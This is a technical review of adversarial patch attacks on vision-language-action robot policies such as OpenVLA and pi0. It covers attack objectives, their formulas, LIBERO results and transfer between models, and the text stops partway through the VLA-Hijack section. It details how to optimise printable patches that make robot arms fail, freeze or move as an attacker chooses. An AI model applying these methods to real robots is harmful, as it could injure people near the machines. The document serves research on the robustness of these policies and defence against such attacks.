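# Adversarial patches against vision-language-action robot policies: attack design, placement and defences

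## How camera-based robot policies work and what an adversarial patch does to them

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and outputs robot movements. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker has optimised to mislead a model, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker can print the patch and leave it on the robot's table, or insert it digitally into the camera feed. The robot may then miss its target, stop moving, or make a movement the attacker chose. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these patches against VLA policies. In simulation, its strongest patch raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, a widely studied policy, from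 23.5% to 100%.

### From image to movement

Patch researchers have tested their attacks on OpenVLA more than on any other policy. Developers at Stanford University, UC Berkeley and several other institutions described it in *OpenVLA* (2024) and released its weights openly, which makes it convenient to attack.

An image passes through four components in order. The vision encoder cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 tiles and turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the tile contains. (Machine-learning papers call these tiles "patches" as well, but they have nothing to do with adversarial patches.) A projector converts the embeddings into the format that a language model takes as input. The backbone, a Llama 2 language model with 7 billion parameters, processes the tiles together with the words of the instruction, and an action head turns the result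 into a movement. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole chain as

$$y = f_{\text{act}}(f_{\text{llm}}([f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)), \text{tok}(c)]))$$

where $x$ is the image, $\text{tok}(c)$ is the instruction split into word pieces, and $y$ is the movement. A patch enters at $f_{\text{v}}$. The layers inside the encoder and the backbone mix information between tiles, so pixels in one corner of the image can change how the network represents objects elsewhere in it.

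The movement consists of seven numbers, one for each degree of freedom (DoF): three changes of position, three of rotation, and the state of the gripper. OpenVLA chooses these numbers the way a language model chooses words. Its developers took the range of each DoF in the training data, cut off the extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. Each bin replaced one of the least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. The model outputs seven of these entries for each movement, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. The policy receives no image history, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, so it bases each decision on a single frame and cannot compare that frame with the one before it.

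Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring action bins differ by only about 0.007. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong choice of class, but a robot arm that lands in the neighbouring bin moves almost exactly as it should have. To make the task fail, an attacker has to push the choice many bins away, or push it a little in the same direction for a long time.

Other policies use flow matching instead of bins. They start from random noise and refine it in several steps into a sequence of movements. The best-known early example is *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles as input. A separate set of weights, the "action expert", then turns noise into a chunk of 50 future actions in ten refinement steps, and the model can control a robot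 at up to 50 Hz. The company has kept this design in later models, and the action expert has grown from 300 million parameters in the original to 860 million in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). An attack on these policies can't shift probability from one bin to another, so it has to work through the refinement process or the image features.

OpenVLA-OFT sits between the two designs. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced it as a modified OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions without refinement steps and can take images from wrist cameras as well as the fixed main camera. The original OpenVLA processes only one image, from the main camera. A second camera may help a robot under attack, since a patch in one view need not appear in the other. Predicting actions in chunks probably does not help in the same way, because the robot carries out several movements based on one corrupted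 image.

### The patch and its optimisation

Pasting a patch into an image is simple to write down. In the notation that Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, and most other papers use, with small variations,

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the patch, $M$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the pixels under the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. A common patch size in this research is 50 × 50 pixels, which covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image.

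A patch is therefore limited in area, but the pixels inside the mask can take any colour. Older attacks on neural networks alter every pixel of the image, each by an amount too small for a person to see. The attacker needs control of the camera feed to do this, whereas a patch only has to be placed in the scene.

Finding the colours resembles training a network in reverse. In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. To optimise a patch, the attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels. The computer pastes the current patch into a recorded frame, runs the policy, and scores the output with an objective that measures how far the attack has got. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each patch pixel would change that score, and moves the pixels a little way in the useful direction. It repeats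 this many times. Lu and colleagues state the general goal as

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, T}\,[\, J(x'(\delta, T); \pi) \,]$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy, $J$ is the objective, $T$ is a random placement or distortion of the patch, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The published attacks differ mostly in their choice of $J$.

Gradient steps on a single frame would produce a pattern that exploits accidents of that frame. If the attacker averages over frames from many moments, scenes and tasks, only changes that help across most of them survive. This produces a universal patch, a single fixed pattern used for all of them. Attackers can also average over random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, a technique called expectation over transformations. This makes the patch less dependent on exact viewing conditions, which matters because a camera never captures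 a printed sheet at exactly the angle of the digital original. The technique only helps with distortions that the attacker thought to include. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled rotations and shears, but not glare or the colours of a cheap printer.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) were the first to combine these ingredients, in an attack on image classifiers. Their sticker changed a network's label for a photographed banana from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. They thought it worked because a classifier must give each image one label, so it learns to detect the most salient item, and the patch was more salient than any real object. That explanation applies less directly to robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a class such as "toaster" has a typical appearance but "move left" does not, because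 the right movement depends on the instruction, the scene and the arm's current position.

Attacks on learned control policies go back to at least 2017, well before the first VLA study. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) extended them to diffusion policies, a family of image-based policies that also refine noise into movements. Each policy in these experiments had learned a single task without written instructions. They tested both faint noise over the whole image and patches placed in the scene, and optimised a separate patch for each task. On one simulated task, a fixed layer of optimised noise cut the success rate from 92% to about 10%, while random noise left it at 88%.

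### What the attacker knows, can place and wants

A claim that a patch "works" means little without the assumptions behind it, and papers in this field make very different ones.

The attacks differ most in how much knowledge of the model they assume. Wang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who has all the victim's parameters and can compute gradients through the entire network. The attack of Xu and colleagues is grey-box because it needs only the encoders' parameters. Xu and colleagues also distinguish access to parameters from knowledge of the design. For instance, one of the attacks by Wang and colleagues relies on knowing that the first three outputs are the arm's position changes. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) limits the attacker's data to the opening part of a task's trajectory, though the attacker still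 needs some of the model's internal signals.

A "black-box" attacker has none of the victim's parameters, but may or may not be able to query it. Lu and colleagues optimise a patch on a model they can access, called the surrogate, and rely on the patch transferring to policies they cannot access. Han and colleagues instead send images and instructions to the victim and record the actions it returns. Their default budget is 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries per patch. An attacker who can leave a printed patch on a workbench but cannot run the robot's software is in the position Lu and colleagues describe.

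Han and colleagues allow the attacker one localised patch in the camera's view and rule out any change to the instruction, the robot's state or the model. Many simulated attacks give the attacker more power than is apparent, because they paste the patch at a fixed position in the image. For a main camera that does not move, this roughly matches a sheet taped to the table, provided that the arm never passes in front of it. It does not match what a wrist camera would see, because a real sheet would drift through the view as the hand moved. Researchers also have to keep the patch from hiding anything important, so Wang and colleagues chose positions where it covered neither the objects nor the robot.

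An untargeted attack only tries to make the robot fail, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific behaviour, such as freezing the arm, driving it forward, or making it carry out a different task. A targeted attack is usually harder to achieve, because there are many ways to fail but few that match the target. It is also always harder to verify, because a robot that fails for an unrelated reason can make the attack look successful.

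### Errors that accumulate and errors that heal

A robot policy runs in a closed loop, unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image. The robot's movement changes the scene, the camera records the changed scene, and the policy computes the next movement from that image. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, warn that a small error at one step may alter the next observation and grow over a long task. Their training adds to the problem, because most of these policies imitate human demonstrations, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). If a patch pushes the arm to a place where no demonstrator went, the camera records images unlike anything in the training data.

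The loop can also correct errors. Each new movement starts from the arm's current position, so a few correct movements can bring it back on course. Whether this happens depends partly on training. Black and colleagues argue that polished demonstrations alone do not teach a model to recover, because they contain so few mistakes. They therefore mixed in large amounts of rougher data.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on long simulated tasks with a patch in view, removed the patch at a chosen moment, and let the same policy continue. The robot finished 77.9% of the tasks when they removed the patch as soon as it had a sustained effect on the actions, but only 36.2% when they waited five more chunks of actions (two seconds of movement).

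As controls, Wu and colleagues replaced the patch's errors with other errors of the same size. After the same two seconds, the robot recovered in 89.9% of cases when these errors pointed in random directions and in 87.0% when they always pointed one way. The robot therefore recovers from most errors of this size, but something about the path along which the patch steers it makes recovery less likely. Wu and colleagues do not know what that is. No object left the workspace and every failed run ran out of time, which suggests that the robot ended up badly placed and late but had not left the scene unrecoverable. All of these results concern one type of patch in simulation.

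### LIBERO and the ways of counting success

Most results in this field come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots acquire new skills without losing old ones. Patch researchers have borrowed 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten:

- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and has to pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location.
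- Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different object.
- Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same and only the goal changes.
- Long: the tasks take many steps.

The simulator counts an episode as a success if every condition on a list holds, for example that the bowl is on the plate. Wang and colleagues run each task 50 times, for 500 episodes per suite, and count a run as failed when it exceeds a maximum number of steps. Even without an attack, OpenVLA fails 11.6% of the Object episodes and 46.3% of the Long ones in their tests.

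A yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish an arm that misses by a centimetre from one that swings across the table, so Wang and colleagues also measure the size of the deviation, using the normalised action discrepancy. For each DoF under attack, they divide the deviation from the correct action by the largest possible deviation, then average the results.

The most common headline measure, attack success rate (ASR), is also the least consistently defined. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these policies, uses three definitions, depending on the attack: the share of trials that fail, the share in which the arm stays still throughout, and the share in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen sequence of actions. Han and colleagues count failed episodes even though their attack is targeted, so a robot with no patch in view already has an ASR of 23.5%. To show that the robot is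 doing what the attacker wanted, they separately report attack precision, the average share of steps that match the target action.

Even for plain failure, the definition can change the result a great deal. Wu and colleagues tested the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long and measured success rates of 54.2% with no patch, 24.2% with a random patch and 0.8% with an optimised one. The same trials support all of these figures:

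| What counts as the attack's success | Result |
|---|---|
| All failed episodes with the optimised patch | 99.2% |
| Success lost, as a share of success with no patch | 98.5% |
| Success lost compared with no patch | 53.4 percentage points |
| Success lost compared with a random patch | 23.4 percentage points |

By the definition in the top row, a patch of meaningless pixels would score 75.8%. A random-patch control, an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place, is therefore important for measuring how much of the lost success comes from covering part of the view. In this experiment, it was more than half. That share depends on the policy. On OpenVLA-OFT, with the same suite of tasks, the random patch lowered success only from 91% to 80%, and the optimised patch lowered it to 9%.

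## Patches optimised to push the robot's actions off course

Attackers of image classifiers usually try to make the correct label less likely. Wang and colleagues argued that this goal is poorly suited to robots, so they designed three objectives based on the arm's movement. They posted the study in November 2024 and published a revised version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. The revision changed one of the three formulas and many of the results.

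### Why a wrong bin is not enough

Switching to the neighbouring action bin changes OpenVLA's output by only about 0.007. In a diagram in the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a jump to a distant bin, which changes the action by 0.889. A hundred one-bin errors in the same direction would add up to about 0.7, less than the single jump, and the robot would have a chance to correct each error along the way.

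As a baseline, they adapted the standard attack on classifiers and named it the Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA). For one DoF, its objective amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UMA}} = \log p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the policy gives to the correct bin, meaning the one that matches the action recorded in the training data. The attacker adjusts the patch to make this number as low as possible. Nothing in the formula depends on where the lost probability goes. If it all goes to the bin next door, the score looks excellent and the robot carries on almost as before.

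### UADA: towards the farthest allowed value

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) gives the lost probability a destination. Each DoF has a lowest and a highest allowed value. For every training frame, the attacker takes whichever of the two lies farther from the correct action and uses it as the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker also needs a measure of where the policy's output currently lies. The most probable bin would be a poor measure, because it stays the same under small changes to the patch and then switches abruptly. UADA therefore uses an average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities:

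$$y_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{b=1}^{n} p_b \cdot \frac{b}{n}$$

Here $p_b$ is the probability of bin $b$ and $n$ is the number of bins. The objective is the squared distance between this average and the target, which the attacker tries to shrink:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = (y_{\text{soft}} - y_{\text{adv}})^2$$

If the attack covers several DoFs, the attacker adds up their squared distances.

Suppose a DoF has five bins instead of 256, labelled 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the correct bin is 0.4. The upper limit is 0.6 away and the lower limit only 0.2, so the target is 1.0. Patch A moves most of the probability to the neighbouring bin, while patch B moves it to 1.0.

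| | 0.2 | 0.4 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Weighted average | UADA loss | UMA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.434 | 0.320 | −0.22 |
| Patch A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.574 | 0.181 | −2.30 |
| Patch B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.854 | 0.021 | −2.30 |

UMA gives the two patches the same score because both leave the correct bin with a probability of 0.10. UADA strongly favours patch B. Even moving one percentage point of probability from the correct bin raises the average by 0.006 if it goes to the far end, compared with 0.002 if it goes to the neighbouring bin.

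The average is only a proxy for the movement, though, because the policy acts on the most probable bin. A patch that produced the probabilities 0, 0.45, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 would have an average of 0.69 and a better UADA score than patch A. The robot would still move correctly, because the 0.4 bin would remain the most probable.

The target also changes from frame to frame. If the correct movement is to the right, the farthest value is hard left, and vice versa. A universal patch has to produce both errors with the same pixels, so a constant push in one direction does not meet the objective in every frame.

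### UPA and TMA: turning the arm, or fixing a value

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) treats the three position DoFs together as an arrow in space. If $y$ is the correct arrow and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is now the arrow that the policy outputs with the patch in view, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}} = \alpha \, \frac{y_{\text{adv}} \cdot y}{\|y_{\text{adv}}\| \, \|y\|} + \beta \, \frac{1}{\|y_{\text{adv}} - y\|_2}$$

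The fraction after $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction after $\beta$ shrinks as the arrows' end points move apart. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and $\beta$ to 0.2.

With these weights, the attack gains much more from turning the arm than from making it overshoot. If the correct step is one unit forward, a patch that shortens it by a tenth scores 2.8. Moving the arm one unit sideways instead lowers the score to 0.14, and moving it one unit backwards lowers it to −0.70. Doubling the backward step improves the score only to −0.73.

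The study's third attack, the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), resembles ordinary training with the wrong answers. The attacker picks one or more DoFs and a value $t$ for each, and minimises the cross-entropy between the policy's output and the bin that contains $t$. For one DoF this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TMA}} = -\log p_t$$

so the loss is lowest when the policy is certain of the attacker's value. In the main experiments, $t$ was 0. For a position DoF, this means no movement along that axis, and the arm did cover less distance along the x-axis when they attacked DoF 1.

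Wang and colleagues also tried to force stronger movements in DoF 1. Average failure rates were 82.5% and 87.8% for targets of 0.5 and −0.5, and 78.4% and 74.2% for targets of 1.0 and −1.0. The policy's output was 0.049 to 0.072 away from the ±0.5 targets and 0.107 to 0.132 away from the ±1.0 targets. The extreme values may be harder to impose because the policy rarely outputs them in normal use.

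### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues attacked four variants of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. They optimised each patch on the Long variant, using data from the Long suite, and then tested it on all four. Three of the four results therefore involve tasks and weights that the optimisation never used. This is a mild form of transfer, because all the variants share a base model.

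The patch covered 5% of the image. In the tests it sat upright at one fixed position per suite, without random shears or rotations. The optimisation took 2,000 rounds of 50 pixel updates each. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that one UADA patch takes about 15 hours to produce on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor.

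Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks by normalised action discrepancy (NAD). For $I$ attacked DoFs, its formula is

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{d^{\,i}_{\text{applied}}}{d^{\,i}_{\text{max}}}$$

where $d_{\text{applied}}$ is the deviation from the correct action and $d_{\text{max}}$ is the largest possible one. Say the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The largest possible deviation is then 1.2, so an output of −0.1 gives an NAD of 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

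The table shows failure rates averaged over the four suites. The last two columns are for patches optimised on BridgeData V2, a dataset of real-robot recordings.

| Attack | DoFs | Failure, LIBERO patch | NAD | Failure, BridgeData patch | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 23.5% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% | – | 28.3% | – |
| UMA | 1 | 99.8% | 14.1% | 73.8% | 26.7% |
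| UMA | 1–3 | 99.5% | 11.4% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| UADA | 1 | 99.8% | 21.0% | 96.8% | 32.6% |
| UADA | 1–3 | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% |
| UPA | 1–3 | 89.7% | 14.5% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| TMA, target 0 | 1–3 | 100% | – | 86.6% | – |

Covering part of the camera's view explains little of the optimised patches' effect. A patch of random noise added only about five percentage points to the failure rate, mostly in the Spatial suite, where failures rose from 15.3% to 28.8%. The noise made almost no difference in the Goal suite.

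For patches optimised on LIBERO, the choice of objective hardly affects the policy's failure rate either. UMA, a baseline expected to be too crude for robots, made the policy fail 99.8% of the time. UPA uses a more elaborate formula but caused fewer failures, mainly because the robot still completed 22% of the Object episodes.

The NAD figures help explain why UMA did so well. UMA could in principle have shifted actions only to neighbouring bins, but its NAD of 14.1% means it moved them by at least 18 bins on average, because the largest possible deviation is always at least half the range, or about 128 bins. UADA's NAD of 21.0% corresponds to at least 27 bins.

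UADA's advantage in simulation is therefore that it causes larger deviations. Wang and colleagues consider this important because larger movements tend to be more violent, and so more dangerous to people nearby. That is plausible, but neither NAD nor the failure rate measures collisions or force. NAD also ignores the direction of errors over time. An arm that jerks left and right by equal amounts gets the same score as one that drifts steadily left, although the second ends up much farther from its goal.

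Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran these attacks in *VLA-Hijack* to compare them with their own, and found much larger differences between objectives than the original study did. They optimised the patches on the Spatial variant for 500 rounds instead of 2,000. UADA on DoFs 1–3 still produced failure rates of 92% to 100% on the four OpenVLA variants. UADA on DoF 1 alone, which had reached 99.8% in the original study, averaged only 39%, against 32% for random noise. UPA on DoFs 1–3 fell from 89.7% to 49%. The original study reports how much failure varied between tasks, but not between separately optimised patches, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the shorter optimisation rather than chance.

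Having less data also weakens the attacks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* tested UADA, UPA and TMA with patches optimised on only the first 40 frames of a trajectory, for 50 iterations. With each attack, an average of 55% to 56% of episodes failed across the four suites, so the choice of objective made almost no difference under these conditions.

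### Why attacks on DoF 4 did less harm

Wang and colleagues also used TMA to hold each DoF at 0 separately. These are the failure rates:

| DoF held at 0 | All suites | Spatial | Object | All suites, BridgeData patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (position, x) | 99.5% | 100% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| 2 (position, y) | 99.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 84.2% |
| 3 (position, z) | 99.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 51.0% |
| 4 (rotation, x) | 67.6% | 94.0% | 37.4% | 58.6% |
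| 5 (rotation, y) | 98.2% | 100% | 92.6% | 68.8% |
| 6 (rotation, z) | 93.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| 7 (gripper) | 87.4% | 99.2% | 86.6% | 88.6% |

With the LIBERO patches, DoF 4 stands out at 67.6%. The paper attributes this to DoF 4 being redundant in many tasks. A robot can pick up a bowl from above without rotating its hand around the x-axis, so the correct value is already close to 0 and forcing it to 0 changes nothing. In one episode, the robot picks up a black bowl and completes the task despite the patch.

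Redundancy can't fully explain these results. Every task in the Spatial suite involves moving a bowl, so redundancy should protect the robot most there. Yet the DoF 4 patch made 94.0% of Spatial episodes fail, compared with 28.8% for random noise. Wang and colleagues describe all three rotations as redundant in their example task, but holding DoF 5 or DoF 6 at 0 made every Spatial episode fail.

The likely reason is that TMA's objective scores only the chosen DoF and leaves the patch free to disturb the other six. A robot under a "DoF 4 attack" may fail because its position is wrong. The table therefore shows how harmful each patch was, not how much the task depends on each DoF. The ranking also changes with the data. Among the BridgeData patches, those aimed at DoFs 3 and 6 did the least harm.

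### Patches optimised on real-robot data

BridgeData V2 contains 60,096 trajectories from 24 environments. Wang and colleagues optimised patches on these recordings with the original OpenVLA model, then pasted them into the LIBERO simulator to attack the four fine-tuned variants. They call this the "physical" setting, but the robot in the test is still a simulated one. (With a real UR10e arm, the failure rate was 43%.)

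This test is harder because the patch is applied to unfamiliar scenes as well as altered network weights, and here the choice of objective affects the failure rate. UADA on DoFs 1–3 still caused every episode to fail, while UMA reached a failure rate of 78.8% and UPA 70.7%. The NAD figures are higher than for the LIBERO patches, even though most of the failure rates are lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the real recordings, which allows larger deviations. NAD is therefore not comparable between the two settings.

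UADA's 100% result is less certain because Wang and colleagues' 2024 version reported much weaker results in the same setting, with an average of 57% for DoFs 1–3 and 53% for DoF 1, both below UMA. That version of UADA minimised the inverse of the deviation from the correct action. Because an inverse flattens as the deviation grows, the attacker gained little by turning a moderate deviation into a large one. The revised formula avoids this problem by using a fixed target at the far end of the range.

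The new formula may well account for the improvement, but the reported evaluation also changed, from 10 trials per suite in the first version to 500 rollouts in the revision. UMA's result for DoFs 1–3 also rose between the versions, from 58% to 79%, although its objective had not changed.

Fu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong result. In their rerun with BridgeData patches, UADA on DoFs 1–3 averaged a 36% failure rate on the four OpenVLA variants, only four points above random noise. The shorter optimisation may again be the reason. Their own attack, which targets the policy's visual features, caused nearly 100% failure on the same four variants with a patch from the same dataset, so a patch optimised on real recordings can work in the simulator. It remains unclear whether UADA patches do so reliably. Lu and colleagues also list UADA results in their comparison, but these are the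 original figures converted to success rates, identical to the decimal, and not a third measurement.

UADA also requires a probability for each action bin, which many newer policies do not provide. Xu and colleagues compared their attack with UADA and UPA only on OpenVLA because they found both difficult to transfer to other models. Fu and colleagues could not optimise these attacks on UniVLA, which represents actions differently. An attacker can still optimise a patch on OpenVLA and show it to another policy, but the effect tends to be weak. On LLaRA, the only other policy Wang and colleagues tested, the patches raised failure rates by at most about 15 percentage points.

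## Patches that attack visual features and carry over to other models

Wang and colleagues tested LLaRA in the VIMA simulator, pasting patches they had made for OpenVLA into a corner of the camera image. On the hardest of four levels, LLaRA failed 66.2% of the time with no patch and between 67.5% and 76.4% with one. They did not test LLaRA with a random patch, so this small effect may come partly from covering a corner of the image.

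An action-based patch exploits the whole model, from pixels to action bins, but another policy may share only the vision encoder. Several groups have therefore targeted image features, the embeddings that the encoder produces. This reduces how much of the model an attacker needs and may also help the patch transfer. Tests of transfer differ widely, however, and may involve a new task, a new fine-tuned version of the same policy, or a policy with another architecture.

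### Disturbing features instead of actions

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) of Xu and colleagues uses two objectives, and the attacker tries to make both as large as possible. Let $p_i$ be the embedding of tile $i$ in the clean image and $p'_i$ its embedding when the patch is in view. The contrastive term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(p_i, p'_j)/\tau)}$$

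where $N$ is the number of tiles and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when each clean tile has its closest match at the same position in the patched image. Raising it scrambles the matches, so the tile that contains a bowl may end up with an embedding more like that of the bare table.

The alignment term compares tiles with the $M$ word pieces of the instruction, whose embeddings are $w_j$:

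$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left| \cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j) \right|$$

It grows whenever the patch changes how closely a tile resembles a word, in either direction. (The paper prints each formula under the other's heading, but the labels and definitions make clear which is which.)

Xu and colleagues gave the contrastive term 80% of the weight. They added this term because some policies link words to images only weakly, so the alignment term has little to disrupt. On $\pi_0$, failures rose clearly as the contrastive term gained weight, but on OpenVLA every weighting worked.

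The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. For the last column, the attacker had access only to the base model that developers fine-tuned to create the policy.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA, policy's own encoder | EDPA, base model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

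With access to the policy's own encoder, EDPA raised failure rates by 74.7 percentage points on OpenVLA, 62.0 on OpenVLA-OFT and 31.4 on $\pi_0$. Xu and colleagues optimised new patches for each policy, so their term "model-agnostic" describes the method rather than the patches. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ also received a separate patch for each of their two cameras, which one printed sheet could not reproduce. On OpenVLA, the new objective gained little over UADA and UPA, which both averaged about 97% failure in the same tests.

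The base-model patches come closer to a real test of transfer. They raised failure rates by 49.8 points on OpenVLA, 27.0 on OpenVLA-OFT and 9.3 on $\pi_0$, but a good part of that came from covering the view. The increases over a random patch were 28, 15 and less than 5 points, respectively.

Changing the task weakened the attack much less. Patches optimised only on frames from the Spatial suite made OpenVLA fail every episode of the other three suites. On those suites, the failure rate rose by 52 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and 30 for $\pi_0$. (The paper reports 33.7 for $\pi_0$ because it subtracts a no-patch average that includes the Spatial suite.) Patches optimised on each suite's own frames were more effective against OpenVLA-OFT, raising its failure rate by 70 points.

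Xu and colleagues also plotted how OpenVLA's language model distributed its attention across the image. With no patch, the instruction's words attended to the arm and the relevant objects, and a random patch hardly changed this. With an EDPA patch in the corner, attention concentrated on the patch in both the first and last layers. EDPA's objectives do not include attention, so this was a side effect, but it suggested a target for later attacks.

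### From OpenVLA to its fine-tuned relatives

UPA-RFAS, the attack of Lu and colleagues, was built for transfer from the start. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Wang and colleagues' UPA.) Its premise is that different policies represent the same image in related ways. Lu and colleagues passed the same images through a surrogate and a target policy and fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other, which explained about 65% of the variance. If the target's features equal the surrogate's features multiplied by a matrix $A$, plus a remainder, it follows that

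$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \geq \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

$\Delta z$ is the change the patch causes in the surrogate's features, and $\Delta g$ is the change it causes in the target's. $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the change in the remainder. A large enough change in the surrogate's features must therefore change the target's features too.

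This guarantee is weaker than it looks, so the case for the attack has to rest on the experiments. Lu and colleagues support the premise with near-perfect correlations along the directions where the two feature spaces match best, but $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the direction where they match worst. If $A$ maps even one direction to zero, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing.

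The patch is optimised for three effects:

- Feature deviation: the total change in the image features should be large, and a contrastive term similar to EDPA's pushes the patched features away from the clean ones.
- Attention capture: the instruction words that matter most should shift their attention to the patch. The objective uses the 30% of word pieces that attend most strongly to the clean image, as a stand-in for the words that drive the action.
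- Semantic misalignment: the features of the patch should resemble general phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and should not resemble the current instruction.

Before each round of updates, the optimisation also adds faint noise to the image to counteract the patch. This imitates a surrogate trained to resist attacks. Earlier work on image classifiers found that attacks developed on such surrogates transfer better to other models.

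Lu and colleagues optimised patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same base model but a different fine-tuning recipe and continuous actions. On a version trained on all four suites together, their UPA-RFAS patch reduced the success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the best action-based patch, from UADA, reduced it to 41.25%. With BridgeData patches, the success rate was 40.25% for UPA-RFAS and 65% for UADA. On four versions that developers had each tuned for one suite, UPA-RFAS reduced average success from 97% to 43.5%, or to 61.5% with a BridgeData patch. These comparisons don't include a random patch, but Xu and colleagues' random patches lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only about 12 points, so covering the view can't explain most of the drop.

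An action-based patch can still work on a model with a new fine-tuning recipe, and even a new way of producing actions, as long as the tasks stay the same. It mostly fails when the tasks and the weights both change. The simulated tests used the OpenVLA variant for the Long suite as the surrogate. On the OpenVLA-OFT version for that suite, the action-based UADA did about as well as UPA-RFAS, and both cut success from 94% to 3% or 4%. On the Spatial and Object versions, UADA left success at 86% or higher, compared with 66% and 43% for UPA-RFAS.

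$\pi_0$ was a much harder target. UPA-RFAS lowered its success rate from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with a BridgeData patch. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a random patch lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate by about 5 points, so most of this effect may not depend on the patch's pattern.

Feature deviation accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. Lu and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time and measured the policy's task success on OpenVLA-OFT with BridgeData patches. Without the feature terms, success rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the semantic term or the added noise changed it by 2 percentage points or less, which is within chance for 400 episodes. Badly chosen phrases in the semantic term weakened the attack more than removing the term did. Success rose to 71.25% with only verbs and 75% with only directions.

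### Policies that produce actions differently

Fu and colleagues propose that a policy has to find the robot's own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their attack, VLA-Hijack, tries to hide the real arm and put the patch in its place. The first part makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \cos(z'_i, z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

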